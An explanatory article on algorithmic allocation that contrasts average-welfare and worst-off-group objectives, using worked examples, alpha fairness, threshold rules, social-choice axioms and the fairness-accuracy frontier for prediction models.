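# Average welfare or the worst-off group: two objectives for algorithmic allocation and where they disagree

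## The two objectives and an example where they disagree

Algorithmic allocation is the use of statistical models and formal rules to decide who receives something in short supply, such as a donated organ, a cash payment or a place on a training course. The designers of such a system must choose its objective. One option is to maximize average welfare, the utilitarian aim of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Another is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which applies an idea of the philosopher John Rawls to groups. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) puts the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, with compromise rules in between.

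The utilitarian objective is more common. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) traces this to economics, from which the designers of allocation algorithms took their measures of success, usually total welfare and occasionally the welfare of the worst-off. Rawls intended his principle of favoring the worst-off for a narrower use than allocating livers or course places. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, point out that he meant it only for the design of social institutions, and only for goods that any rational person would want.

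### What an allocation decision is

In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) describe the basic situation, in which an institution has a fixed number of units of some good, fewer than the number of candidates, and must choose who gets one. The units are identical and indivisible, and only one person can hold each. Other goods, such as money and hours of service, can be divided. For those, *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) lets each person's share be any fraction between 0 and 1.

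Systems of this kind are already in use. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which manages organ donation in the UK, has matched livers to the adults most likely to benefit from them, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. In 2020, Togo's government sent emergency cash to people whom a machine-learning model had identified as poor from their mobile-phone records. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped design the programme and then evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Turkey's employment service uses AI to sort jobseekers into three levels by their risk of staying unemployed for more than six months, according to Euroguidance's *AI supported profile counselling in Turkish employment service*.

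An allocation decision has three steps: predicting something about people, valuing the possible outcomes, and choosing who gets the resource. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) lists corresponding ingredients: a set of data, a function that values outcomes, and a limit on how many people the institution can help. In Togo, the prediction was an estimate of how poor each phone subscriber was, and the valuation was the government's decision to put the poorest first. The budget, which covered 29% of people in the eligible areas, then determined who was chosen.

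One step can go wrong while the others are sound. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model missed 53% of the people who were actually in the poorest 29%, compared with 59 to 78% for the other methods available to the government. These misses are prediction errors. Whether the poorest should come first is a question about values, which improving the model would not settle.

Kuppler and colleagues treat fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, object that only decisions change lives, so fairness is a property of the whole system. Both groups accept that a prediction does not determine the decision. For example, a bank that knows an applicant's chance of repaying may still have to consider the interest rate and its own strategy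 before it lends.

### The objectives as formulas

*Welfare* is a number that measures how well a person fares under an allocation, such as income, years of life or probability of survival. *Need* is how badly off a person is without the resource. *Gain* is how much the resource would improve a person's welfare; statisticians call it the treatment effect. The *budget* is the fixed amount of the resource to share out.

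Chen and Hooker put these quantities together in a small model of medical triage, where welfare is measured in years of life adjusted for their quality. Let bᵢ be the welfare of person i without treatment and gᵢ the gain from it, and let xᵢ equal 1 if the person gets treatment and 0 if not. Welfare under the allocation is then

uᵢ = bᵢ + gᵢxᵢ

If treating person i costs cᵢ, the total cost of the people treated cannot exceed the budget B. When treatment costs the same for everyone, this means that at most m people can be treated.

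The *average-welfare objective* is to choose the allocation with the highest mean welfare over all n people:

maximise (1/n) × Σ uᵢ, summing over everyone

The *worst-group objective* is to choose the allocation under which the group with the lowest mean welfare does best. Write W(G) for the mean of uᵢ over the members of group G:

maximise the smallest W(G) among all groups G

The average-welfare objective does not take need into account. The sum of the bᵢ is the same whomever the institution selects, so the mean varies only with the gains of the people selected. With m places of equal cost, the institution maximises the mean by giving them to the m people who would gain most. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, prove this as a special case of a more general ranking rule. *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location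 planning* makes the same point about wealth, that it makes no difference to the average whether the rich or the poor become richer.

Gain still matters under the worst-group objective, but only within the worst-off group. As long as one group has the lowest mean, giving a place to someone outside it does not improve the objective, while giving a place to a member raises the group's mean by that member's gain divided by the group's size. The places therefore go to the members who gain most, who are not necessarily those in the worst condition.

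Need and gain can be closely linked, as in the British liver scheme. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the benefit of a transplant as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant, and describes the result as combining need with utility. This benefit is gᵢ in the notation above. Need counts only through the subtraction, so a patient who would soon die without a transplant can score highly, but not if the liver would add little time.

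### One hundred places

Suppose an agency has 100 places on a programme and 1,000 people who would benefit from one. Group A has 800 people at welfare 60, each of whom would gain 20 from a place. Group B has 200 people at welfare 40, each of whom would gain 10. Before the agency allocates any places, mean welfare is 56.

Giving all the places to A adds 100 × 20 = 2,000 units of welfare. This raises the overall mean for the 1,000 people by 2 points, to 58, and leaves B's mean at 40. Giving all the places to B adds only 1,000 units, so the overall mean reaches 57, but B has only 200 people, so its mean rises by 5 points, to 45. The average-welfare objective therefore selects A, and the worst-group objective selects B. Each place moved from A to B lowers the overall mean by 0.01 points and raises B's mean by 0.05 points.

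If B's gain rises from 10 to 25 and nothing else changes, the 100 places add 2,500 units in B, more than they could add in A, and B is the better choice under both objectives.

| Gain per place in B | Who gets the 100 places | Mean of A | Mean of B | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 62.5 | 40 | 58 |
| 10 | B | 60 | 45 | 57 |
| 25 | A | 62.5 | 40 | 58 |
| 25 | B | 60 | 52.5 | 58.5 |

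B is the needier group in all four rows. The rows differ in how much B's members would gain, so an agency that knows only who is needy cannot tell which half of the table describes its situation.

Looking for a change that everyone would accept does not avoid the choice between the objectives either. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, such as filling an empty place. Moving all the places from A to B is not a Pareto improvement, even in the version where both objectives favour the move, because 100 people in A would each lose 20.

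Austria's labour market provides a real example of both halves of the table. Its public employment service commissioned a model, AMAS, to sort jobseekers into high, medium and low prospects of finding work. The low group was for people with less than a 25% chance of at least six months' unsubsidised work in the next two years. The service planned to move costly programmes from the low group to the medium one because it believed people with low prospects benefited too little. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) tested that belief. The study used a close copy of the model to sort people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared those who had entered a programme with similar people who had not.

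The belief held up for training by outside providers. After three years, this training had raised the share of participants in unsubsidised work by 4.5 percentage points in the medium group and 2.3 in the low group. If welfare means having an unsubsidised job, these training places should go to the medium group under the average-welfare objective and to the low group under the worst-group objective. Direct job creation, which places people in temporary subsidised jobs in public and non-profit enterprises, raised the share by 4.4 points in the medium group and 5.6 in the low group, so both objectives favour the low group. Subsidies for courses on the open market also had a larger effect in the low group, at 6.5 points compared with 5.7 in the medium group.

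The effect of wage subsidies is harder to estimate, because some employers would have hired the same people without one. If none of the subsidised jobs would otherwise have existed, the effect was 18.3 points in the medium group and 23.9 in the low group, but if all of them would have, it was 1.0 in the medium group and zero in the low group. Eppel and colleagues still judge the subsidies more effective in the low group because, they argue, employers are more likely to hire people with medium prospects anyway. None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, and the effects varied considerably among people within the same group.

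The model could not have settled the matter by itself, because it predicted people's prospects, which measure need, while the case for moving the programmes rested on how much people would gain from them. The data protection authority stopped the model in 2020, and it never went into use. A federal court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system did not breach European data protection law (Eurofound, 2025), but the service had already had to delete the data and the project remains closed, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

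### Three things called "the worst off"

Writers on allocation use "the worst off" to mean a person, a group, or a group for which a model predicts badly, and these can be different people.

The worst-off person is the individual with the lowest welfare, and a rule that maximises the minimum is called *maximin*. Suppose that everyone in B has a welfare of exactly 40. B has 200 people and the agency has only 100 places, so at least 100 people stay at 40 whatever it does. The minimum is 40 whether the places go to B, to A or to no one, so maximin, oddly, ranks all three choices equally. Chen and Hooker describe a similar case, in which maximin gives no reason to hand out leftover resources. The usual fix is *leximin*, which breaks ties by comparing the welfare of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Leximin would give the places to B.

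The worst-off group is the one with the lowest mean, so it may not contain the worst-off person. If one member of A stood at 10, that person would be the worst off, but B would still be the worst-off group. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) compare giving aid to individuals with giving it to whole groups. Individual-level allocation starts with the person who has the lowest welfare and works upwards. Unit-level allocation picks the worst-off units, such as districts, and aids everyone in them. It wastes some aid on people who are doing well, but it needs much less data, and Jacobsen and Kohli find it more efficient when budgets are small, data is expensive and inequality is high. They also assume that aid raises everyone's welfare by the same amount up to a ceiling. A poorer person then never gains less than a richer one, which rules out the original numbers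 in the 100-place example.

The third usage comes from machine learning, where the worst-off group is the one for which a model has the highest error rate. The worst-group objective for a prediction model is to minimize the highest error rate of any group. The group with that error rate may still have high welfare. Suppose the agency's model misjudges 12% of the people in A and 5% of those in B. A is now the worst-off group in the machine-learning sense, although its members have welfare 60 against B's 40, and a developer pursuing the worst-group objective will work on the errors in A. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) connects prediction more closely to welfare by scoring each group on its expected number of true positives, the people whom the model rightly selects, as a proxy for what the group gains. The proxy is rough because it counts every correct selection equally, whether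 the person gains 10 or 25.

A *parity rule* is a third kind of aim, alongside the average and the worst group. It compares groups with each other and maximises neither quantity. As Scantamburlo and colleagues observe, the common rules of this kind all require some probability to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, the simplest, requires equal rates of selection:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

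In the example, with B's gain back at 10, this means a place for 10% of each group, or 80 places for A and 20 for B. The overall mean is then 57.8 and B's mean is 41, below their respective maximums of 58 and 45. With B's gain at 25, the same split gives 58.1 overall and 42.5 for B, both lower than if every place went to B.

Chen and colleagues explain that this happens because parity measures count how many people an institution selects from each group without measuring how selection affects them. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) expresses demographic parity as a score, 1 minus the absolute difference between the two groups' selection rates. The 80–20 split gets the maximum score of 1, and so does giving nobody a place.

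## Rules that lie between the average and the minimum

Each of the 100 places in the example adds 20 units of welfare if it goes to someone in group A and 10 if it goes to someone in group B. A rule therefore moves a place from A to B only if it gives a unit of welfare in B more than twice the weight of a unit in A. The average-welfare objective weights all units equally, while the worst-group objective counts only the units in B as long as B has the lower mean. Many rules lie between these extremes, and they differ mainly in what determines the extra weight on B.

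### Alpha fairness

The best-known family of such rules is alpha fairness, which has a single parameter, α, for inequality aversion. For positive welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, the score of an allocation is

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

At α = 0 the score is total welfare, so the rule is the average-welfare objective. As α goes to infinity, the lowest welfare dominates the sum and the rule becomes maximin. The case α = 1 is known as proportional fairness or the Nash bargaining solution, and engineers use it to share bandwidth and to time traffic signals.

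Chen and Hooker express α as an exchange rate. One more unit for person i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by a better-off person j. If j has 60 units and i has 40, the rate is 1.5 at α = 1, 2.25 at α = 2 and about 7.6 at α = 5.

The formula applies to groups if group means replace the uᵢ and each term is weighted by the group's size. The raw scores are hard to interpret, but a weighted power mean ranks allocations the same way and is in units of welfare. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* uses this mean. If A and B are the two group means, the power mean is (0.8 × A^(1−α) + 0.2 × B^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), or A^0.8 × B^0.2 at α = 1.

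| α | Score if A gets all places | Score if B gets all places | Best number of places for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.00 | 57.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 57.16 | 56.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.18 | 56.25 | 62 |
| 5 | 52.61 | 54.85 | 100 |
| to infinity | 40.00 | 45.00 | 100 |

Giving everything to A still scores higher than giving everything to B at α = 1, but slightly lower at α = 2. The order changes at about α = 1.9.

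At α = 2, though, splitting the places scores higher than giving them all to either group. Moving a place from A to B raises the score whenever (A's mean / B's mean)^α is above 2. When A has all the places, the ratio of the means is 62.5/40, or 1.56, so the first move raises the score only if α is above 1.55. Each move narrows the gap between the means, so the next one requires a higher α, and the last raises the score only if α is above 2.41. At α = 2 the agency should give B 62 places, which results in means of 60.95 for A and 43.1 for B and a score of 56.29.

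The analysis so far treats everyone in a group as if they were at the group's mean. Chen and colleagues instead apply alpha fairness to individuals and prove that the best m people to select are those whose selection raises the score most. At α = 1, a place raises the score by log(80/60) = 0.288 for a member of A and log(50/40) = 0.223 for a member of B. At α = 2, the increases are 0.0042 for A and 0.0050 for B. Because everyone within a group is identical, all the places switch to B at once, at just under α = 1.6. At α = 1.7, applying alpha fairness to individuals gives B every place, while applying it to groups gives B only some, so an institution that adopts alpha fairness has to specify which version it uses.

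A high α does not require selecting people whom selection would hurt. In one case that Chen and colleagues model, selection would harm a third of a disadvantaged group, as when borrowers get a mortgage they cannot repay and face eviction. As α rises, the share of the group selected approaches two-thirds but does not exceed it.

Chen and Hooker see no way to interpret the α in alpha fairness apart from its role in the formula, so it is hard to say which value suits a given application. They also point out that when α is 1 or more, an equal distribution sometimes scores no better than an extremely unequal one. For example, at α = 1, welfare levels of 10 and 10 for two people score the same as 1 and 100, or 0.1 and 1,000.

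The choice of zero can also change the answer. The formula needs positive numbers, and Chen and colleagues suggest shifting the scale upwards where necessary. But adding 100 to everyone's welfare in the example shrinks the ratio between the groups, so at α = 2 giving all the places to A again beats giving them all to B. Years of life have a natural zero, but a score on a satisfaction survey may not.

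### Ranks, mixtures and floors

Rank-weighted rules sort people from worst off to best off and add up their welfare, weighting each person by rank alone, regardless of how far apart people are. The weights never rise from the worst off to the best off. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) calls this the generalised Gini family. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin.

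If three people are at 10, 20 and 60, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the weighted average is (30 + 40 + 60)/6 = 21.7, compared with an ordinary mean of 30. A unit for the poorest person counts three times as much as a unit for the richest, and would even if they were only one point apart.

The simplest member of the family mixes the two objectives directly:

(1 − ρ) × mean + ρ × minimum

*An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* (Bossert and Kamaga, 2018) and *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice* (Schneider and Kim, 2020) both derive this mixture from axioms. If the minimum is the lowest group mean, giving all the places to A scores 58 − 18ρ and giving them all to B scores 57 − 12ρ. Giving them to B scores higher if ρ is above 1/6, the value at which a unit in B counts twice as much as a unit in A. That weight stays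 the same as the gap narrows, so no split does better than giving every place to one group, which is A if ρ is below 1/6 and B if it is above.

ρ can also be read as the amount of freedom an adversary has in a game. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* describes this game, in which a designer builds a world and the adversary then decides who the designer will be in it. An unrestricted adversary always picks the worst-off person, so the designer should maximise the minimum. If the adversary must draw people in their true proportions, the designer should maximise the average. In the example, the designer's true chance of landing in B is one in five. The designer should switch to B if the adversary can raise that chance above one in three, which is equivalent to ρ being above 1/6.

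A *floor* keeps the average as the objective but sets a minimum that every group must reach. If B's mean must be at least 42, the agency gives B 40 places and A the other 60, and the overall mean is 57.6. Each further point on the floor lowers the overall mean by 0.2 points. A floor of 40 changes nothing, and no allocation can meet a floor of 46. A floor is probably the easiest of these parameters to explain to the public because it is a level of welfare, but whoever sets it must first know roughly what is attainable.

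### Threshold rules

Alan Williams and Richard Cookson, who work on health economics, proposed rules for two people that switch between the two objectives at a set gap in welfare. John Hooker and H. Paul Williams extended one of these to any number of people. With u_min as the lowest welfare and Δ as the threshold, their score is

W(u) = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

The rule counts anyone whose welfare is within Δ of the lowest welfare, u_min, as if they were at u_min. It counts everyone else at their own welfare, apart from constants that keep the score continuous. The rule is utilitarian at Δ = 0 and maximin once Δ is larger than any possible gap in welfare.

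Between those values, the rule can behave surprisingly, because it stops giving priority to the worst-off when the gap between groups is wide. In the example, the gap between the group means runs from 22.5, if A gets all the places, to 15, if B does. With Δ = 10, A is always too far ahead to count as disadvantaged, so the group version of the rule is utilitarian and gives A everything. B gets everything once Δ passes 16.25. The loss of priority is deliberate, because the rule is meant to stop pursuing fairness when doing so would reduce total welfare too much.

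Williams and Cookson's other rule does the reverse, applying the utilitarian objective while gaps are small and switching to maximin when they exceed Δ. Chen and Hooker extend it to many people. In the example, it moves places to B until the gap has fallen to Δ. With Δ = 18, B gets 60 places, and the means are 61 for A and 43 for B. With Δ = 10, B gets all 100 places because the gap never falls to 10, which is the opposite of the Hooker–Williams result for the same Δ.

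The Hooker–Williams score also ignores differences among the disadvantaged. With Δ = 3, three people at 0, 1 and 1 score the same as three at 0, 3 and 3. The score can also fall when a better-off person gives to a worse-off one. Three people at 0, 1 and 5 score 8, but moving one unit from the third person to the second leaves them at 0, 2 and 4, which scores 7. To fix this, Chen and Hooker maximise a sequence of scores, which settles the welfare of the worst-off person, then the second worst-off, and so on, while Δ still limits how much total welfare can be lost.

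### Exponential weights for prediction errors

Prediction models have losses instead of welfare, and a loss can be zero, which makes alpha fairness inconvenient. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an exponential formula. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on person i, the designer minimises

L = (1/λ) × log((1/n) × Σ e^(λℓᵢ))

L approaches the average loss as λ approaches zero, and the largest individual loss as λ goes to infinity. In each training step, a person's weight is proportional to e^(λℓᵢ). Someone with a loss of 3 therefore counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as someone with a loss of 1 at λ = 1, but only 1.2 times as much at λ = 0.1. Rigobon interprets λ as the risk aversion of someone who does not know which person in the data they will be.

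Here the weights depend on differences between losses, whereas in alpha fairness they depend on ratios of welfare. Adding a constant to every loss does not affect the choice of model, but doubling every loss has the same effect on that choice as doubling λ. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only for a particular unit of loss.

Rigobon also gives a version for groups, which averages over groups regardless of their size, so it does not become the average-welfare objective as λ approaches zero. With error rates of 12% for the 800 people in A and 5% for the 200 in B, the average over groups is 8.5%, while the average over people is 10.6%.

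Rigobon trained logistic regression models with the individual formula on five public datasets. In two of them, raising λ reduced the largest individual loss but increased the average loss. These two were COMPAS, which holds arrest records from Florida, and a set of crime statistics for US communities. In the other three, the largest loss hardly improved. On COMPAS, raising λ also brought the losses of racial groups closer together, but by increasing both the average group loss and the largest one. These losses were measured on the training data, so they do not show how the models would perform on new people.

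### The axioms that separate the two ends

The formulas give no reason to choose one end of the range over the other. Economists have approached this choice by listing properties, or axioms, that a rule might have and proving which rules have them. The classic results, in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), concern individuals and characterise leximin instead of maximin.

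Utilitarianism and leximin share three axioms. *Anonymity* means that it does not matter who has which welfare level, so for two people, (40, 60) is as good as (60, 40). *Strong Pareto* means that an outcome is better if someone gains and no one loses, so (40, 80) is better than (40, 60). Maximin violates this axiom because it ranks those two outcomes equally, since the minimum is 40 in both. *Independence* means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two outcomes.

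One further axiom singles out utilitarianism. It requires the ranking to stay the same if each person's welfare shifts by a constant, which can differ between people, or if everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number. A rule that obeys this axiom cannot use information about who is worse off than whom. Between (40, 80) and (45, 70), utilitarianism picks the first, which has the higher total, and leximin picks the second. If the first person's welfare rises by 100 in both outcomes, giving (140, 80) and (145, 70), utilitarianism still picks the first, but leximin switches to it because the second person is now the worst-off.

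d’Aspremont and Gevers credit the short proof to the mathematician John Milnor. Take two outcomes with the same total, such as (40, 80) and (50, 70). From each position, subtract the smaller of the two entries, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). The axiom says that this does not affect the ranking, and anonymity says that the results are equally good, so the original outcomes were too. With more people, it may be necessary to sort and subtract several times. If the totals differ, as with (40, 80) and (50, 68), take 1 from each person in the first outcome to get (39, 79). The totals now match, so (39, 79) is as good as (50, 68), and by strong Pareto (40, 80) is better.

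Adding *extreme equity* to the three shared axioms gives leximin instead. This axiom applies when two outcomes differ only for two people, each outcome is better for one of them, and the same person is worse off in both. The outcome that is better for the worse-off person must then rank higher, however small that person's gain and however large the other's loss. For example, (41, 50) is better than (40, 80), and would be better than (40, 1,000).

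The axiom can justify large total losses for a small gain, because such conflicts can be chained together. Suppose four people start at (40, 80, 80, 80). The first step raises the first person to 40.3 and lowers the second to 50. The next raises the first to 40.6 and lowers the third to 50, and the last raises the first to 41 and lowers the fourth to 50. Each step is acceptable under extreme equity, so a gain of 1 for the worst-off person outweighs a total loss of 90 for the others. Alpha fairness limits such exchanges for any finite α. At α = 2, with one person at 40 and another at 60, a small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one improves the outcome only if more than 44% of it arrives.

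### What each rule needs to know about people

Utilitarianism, at one end of the range, requires comparing the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss, but not knowing which of them is better off. Leximin, at the other end, requires only a ranking of people from worst off to best off. Squaring everyone's welfare, for instance, keeps people in the same order, so the leximin ranking of allocations stays the same. The utilitarian ranking can change. The allocation (50, 72) has a higher total than (40, 80), but a lower one after squaring (7,684 against 8,000).

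Some comparison of welfare between people is unavoidable. By Kenneth Arrow's theorem, a rule that cannot make such comparisons can satisfy both independence and strong Pareto only if one fixed person always gets their way.

d’Aspremont and Gevers use this contrast for another route to leximin. Suppose a rule can compare levels of welfare but not gains, and that people who are indifferent between two outcomes have no influence on their ranking, an axiom called *separability*. Together with the three shared axioms, this leaves just two rules. Either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict or the better-off person does, and ruling out the latter gives leximin. Restricting a rule to comparisons of levels therefore removes any room for compromise.

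Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, use decisions under uncertainty to separate the sum from the plain minimum. Suppose a safe plan gives two people (4, 4) in any event, while a risky plan gives them (10, 3) in one event and (3, 10) in another. Whichever event occurs, maximin chooses the safe plan and the sum chooses the risky one. If the events are equally likely and plans are judged by expected welfare, the risky plan gives (6.5, 6.5), so maximin switches to it and the sum still chooses it. If no one knows the probabilities and each person considers their own worst case, the risky plan becomes (3, 3), so the sum switches to the safe plan and maximin still chooses it. The sum is therefore consistent when plans are judged by expected welfare, and maximin is consistent when they are judged by each person's worst case.

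The rules in between require comparisons of both welfare levels and gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers ended their 1977 paper by asking which rules satisfy the other axioms, including separability, when both comparisons are possible. Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, recount the answer that Deschamps and Gevers gave in 1978. If the ranking must not depend on the zero or the unit of a common welfare scale, the only rules that satisfy the axioms are leximin, its mirror image that favours the best-off, and rules that rank by total welfare except perhaps in ties.

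Every compromise therefore has to break one of these conditions. Alpha fairness depends on where the zero is, and exponential weighting depends on the unit. The mixture and most other rank-weighted rules break separability. Take the mixture with ρ = 0.5 and compare (40, 80) with (45, 70), adding a third person whose welfare is the same in both. If that person is at 100, the mixture picks (45, 70) because it raises the minimum. If that person is at 10, the minimum is 10 either way, so the mixture picks (40, 80) for its higher total. Whether this is a defect is open to dispute, since someone who cares about relative position may think that the third person's welfare should matter.

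Nakada and Sakamoto reject the conditions on zeros and units. In their view, these conditions restrict the mathematical form of a rule, have no moral significance, and do not capture whether welfare is comparable between people. They attribute the difference between the average and minimum ends of the range to *continuity*, the requirement that a tiny change in welfare should not overturn a clear ranking. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (40, 1,000) above (40, 41), but even a tiny increase in the first person's welfare in the second outcome reverses the order.

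Nakada and Sakamoto's family of rules uses thresholds to divide welfare into bands. People in a lower band have absolute priority over those in a higher one, while ordinary trade-offs apply within each band. Suppose there are two people, one threshold at 50, and plain addition within the bands. Welfare levels of (41, 51) then rank above (40, 100), because the person below 50 gains. But (20, 45) ranks above (25, 35), because both people are below 50 and the total is higher. With no thresholds, the family consists of rules that add up some increasing function of each person's welfare, as utilitarianism and alpha fairness do. With a threshold at every rational number, no two people at different levels share a band, and the rule is leximin.

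## When the two objectives choose differently, and what the difference costs

Maximizing average welfare and maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group often lead to the same allocation. Whether they do depends on which combinations of group outcomes an institution can achieve. Rules that fall between these two objectives matter only when the objectives lead to different allocations.

### Groups that do not compete

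Suppose a hospital screens two groups, Red and Blue, for a disease. It can test everyone and set a separate cut-off for each group. With the best cut-offs, it misdiagnoses 10% of Red patients and 20% of Blue patients.

Changing Red's cut-off has no effect on Blue's diagnoses, so the hospital can choose the best cut-off for each group separately. The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size, so it is lowest when both rates are at their lowest. Blue then has the higher rate, 20%, which no other choice could reduce. The cut-offs that minimize the average error rate therefore also minimize the error rate of the worst-off group.

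The worst-group objective can permit pointless losses. If Red's error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the highest group rate would still be 20%, so both outcomes would score the same. An institution that adopts this objective needs a tie-breaking rule, such as leximin, to exclude such losses.

### A shared budget

With a fixed budget, a place that goes to A cannot go to B. The two objectives still agree if the worst-off group gains the most per unit of budget and stays the worst off until the budget is spent. The 100-place example meets both conditions when B's gain is 25, because A's gain is 20 and B ends at 52.5, still below A's 60.

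Differences in cost can make the two objectives disagree where they would otherwise agree. If a place in B cost twice as much as a place in A, perhaps because B's members live in remote villages, a gain of 25 would be only 12.5 per unit of budget. Maximising average welfare would then favour A again, while maximising the worst-off group's welfare would mean buying 50 places for B, raising its mean to 46.25.

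The two objectives can disagree even when B gains more on average than A, because gains vary within B. Suppose that 50 members of B would gain 55 each and the other 150 would gain 15 each, which still averages 25. Under the average-welfare objective, those 50 get places and the remaining 50 places go to members of A, who would gain 20 each. Under the worst-group objective, all 100 places go to B. The Austrian job programmes may be such a case, since their effects varied considerably within each group.

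Finally, the worst-off group may overtake the other. If each place in B added 50, giving B all 100 places would raise its mean to 65 and leave A worst off at 60. The average-welfare objective would choose this allocation, for an overall mean of 61. The worst-group objective would give B only 82 places, leaving both groups at about 60.5. In this case, the average-welfare objective gives more to the group that started out worse off.

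As in the 100-place example, maximin over persons ranks all allocations equally when the budget cannot reach everyone at the bottom. The average-welfare optimum then satisfies maximin, but only because every allocation does. When B's gain is 10, the minimum stays at 40 until the 200th place raises it to 50. Maximin also ranks all allocations equally, at any budget, if no treatment can help the worst-off person. For example, if someone in A is at 10 and would gain nothing from a place, the minimum is 10 whatever the agency does. A group mean is less likely to stay fixed, because it rises a little with each member who benefits.

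### The weights behind a worst-group choice

When the objectives conflict, they differ in how much weight they give each group. Suppose the attainable outcomes form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. Then any allocation that the worst-group objective selects also maximises some weighted average of the group means.

To see why, let t be the highest minimum that the institution can reach. The set of attainable outcomes then does not overlap with the set of outcomes in which every group is above t. Both sets are convex, so a straight line (or a plane, with more groups) separates them. The slope of that line gives a set of non-negative weights under which no attainable outcome has a weighted average above t. The worst-group choice puts every group at t or higher, so its weighted average is at least t, and no attainable outcome has a higher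 one.

In the original example, where B's gain is 10, moving a place from A to B lowers A's mean by 0.025 and raises B's by 0.05. The weighted average therefore rises if B's mean has more than half the weight of A's. If the weights add up to 1, B's must be above 1/3, the same threshold as in the adversary's game, and any weight from 1/3 to 1 makes the worst-group choice optimal. The average-welfare objective weights B's mean by its share of the population, 1/5, which is below the threshold, so the objectives disagree. With a gain of 25, the threshold falls to 1/6, and B's population share exceeds it.

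In general, the two objectives can agree only when the population shares are among the group weights under which the worst-group choice maximizes weighted average welfare. If they are not, those weights measure the disagreement, as in the example, where B's members must get double weight. Some training algorithms for prediction models search for such weights.

Without convexity, the worst-group objective can select a plan that no weighted average would. Suppose an agency must choose one of three plans, which would give two groups welfare of (10, 2), (2, 10) and (5, 5). The worst-group objective selects the third. No weighted average does, because the third plan always scores 5 and, whatever the weights, one of the other two scores at least 6. A coin toss between the first two plans would give each group an expected 6, which beats (5, 5), but one group would still end up with 2. The coin toss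 is therefore better only for someone who judges plans by their expected outcomes.

### One prediction rule for two groups

Prediction models often have no limited resource to divide, since a correct diagnosis for one patient does not prevent a correct diagnosis for another. The two objectives can still conflict because a single rule has to serve everyone. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2026) analyses this case.

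In their model, an algorithm takes inputs such as scans and lab results and makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. Every algorithm produces a pair of errors, Red's average loss and Blue's average loss. The *feasible set* contains every pair that some algorithm can produce from the given inputs, and it is convex because algorithms may randomise. On a graph with Red's error on the horizontal axis and Blue's on the vertical, the groups have equal errors along the 45-degree line.

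The analysis depends on three points in the set: Red's best point, where Red's error is lowest; Blue's best point, where Blue's error is lowest; and the point where the gap between the two groups' errors is smallest. Inputs are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error at both Red's and Blue's best points, leaving aside some borderline cases. Otherwise they are *group-balanced*, which typically means that each group has the lower error at its own best point.

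Liang and colleagues count lower errors for both groups as a gain in accuracy and a smaller gap between them as a gain in fairness. A feasible pair of group errors is on their *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other feasible pair does at least as well on both errors and the gap, and strictly better on at least one of the three. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from Red's best point to Blue's, and any move along it helps one group and hurts the other. With skewed inputs, the frontier also includes a stretch from the disadvantaged group's best point to the point with the smallest gap, along which both groups' errors rise as the gap narrows.

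Suppose 80% of patients are Red, and the designer starts with the algorithm that is best for Red, which has errors of 10% for Red and 30% for Blue. Liang and colleagues show that a designer can trace the frontier by switching the decision for one type of input at a time, beginning with the switch that reduces Blue's error most relative to the error it adds for Red.

In the balanced version, the first switch raises Red's error from 10% to 14% and lowers Blue's from 30% to 18%. The second raises Red's to 22% and lowers Blue's to 10%, and this is Blue's best point. In the skewed version, the first switch raises Red's error from 10% to 14% and lowers Blue's from 30% to 20%, and this is already Blue's best point. A further switch raises both errors to 22%.

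| Inputs | Lowest average error | Lowest worst-group error | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10, 30 (average 14) | 16, 16 (average 16) | 16, 16 (average 16) |
| Skewed | 10, 30 (average 14) | 14, 20 (average 15.2) | 22, 22 (average 22) |
| Skewed, plus group identity | 10, 20 (average 12) | 10, 20 (average 12) | 20, 20 (average 20) |

*Each cell gives Red's error, then Blue's, in per cent.*

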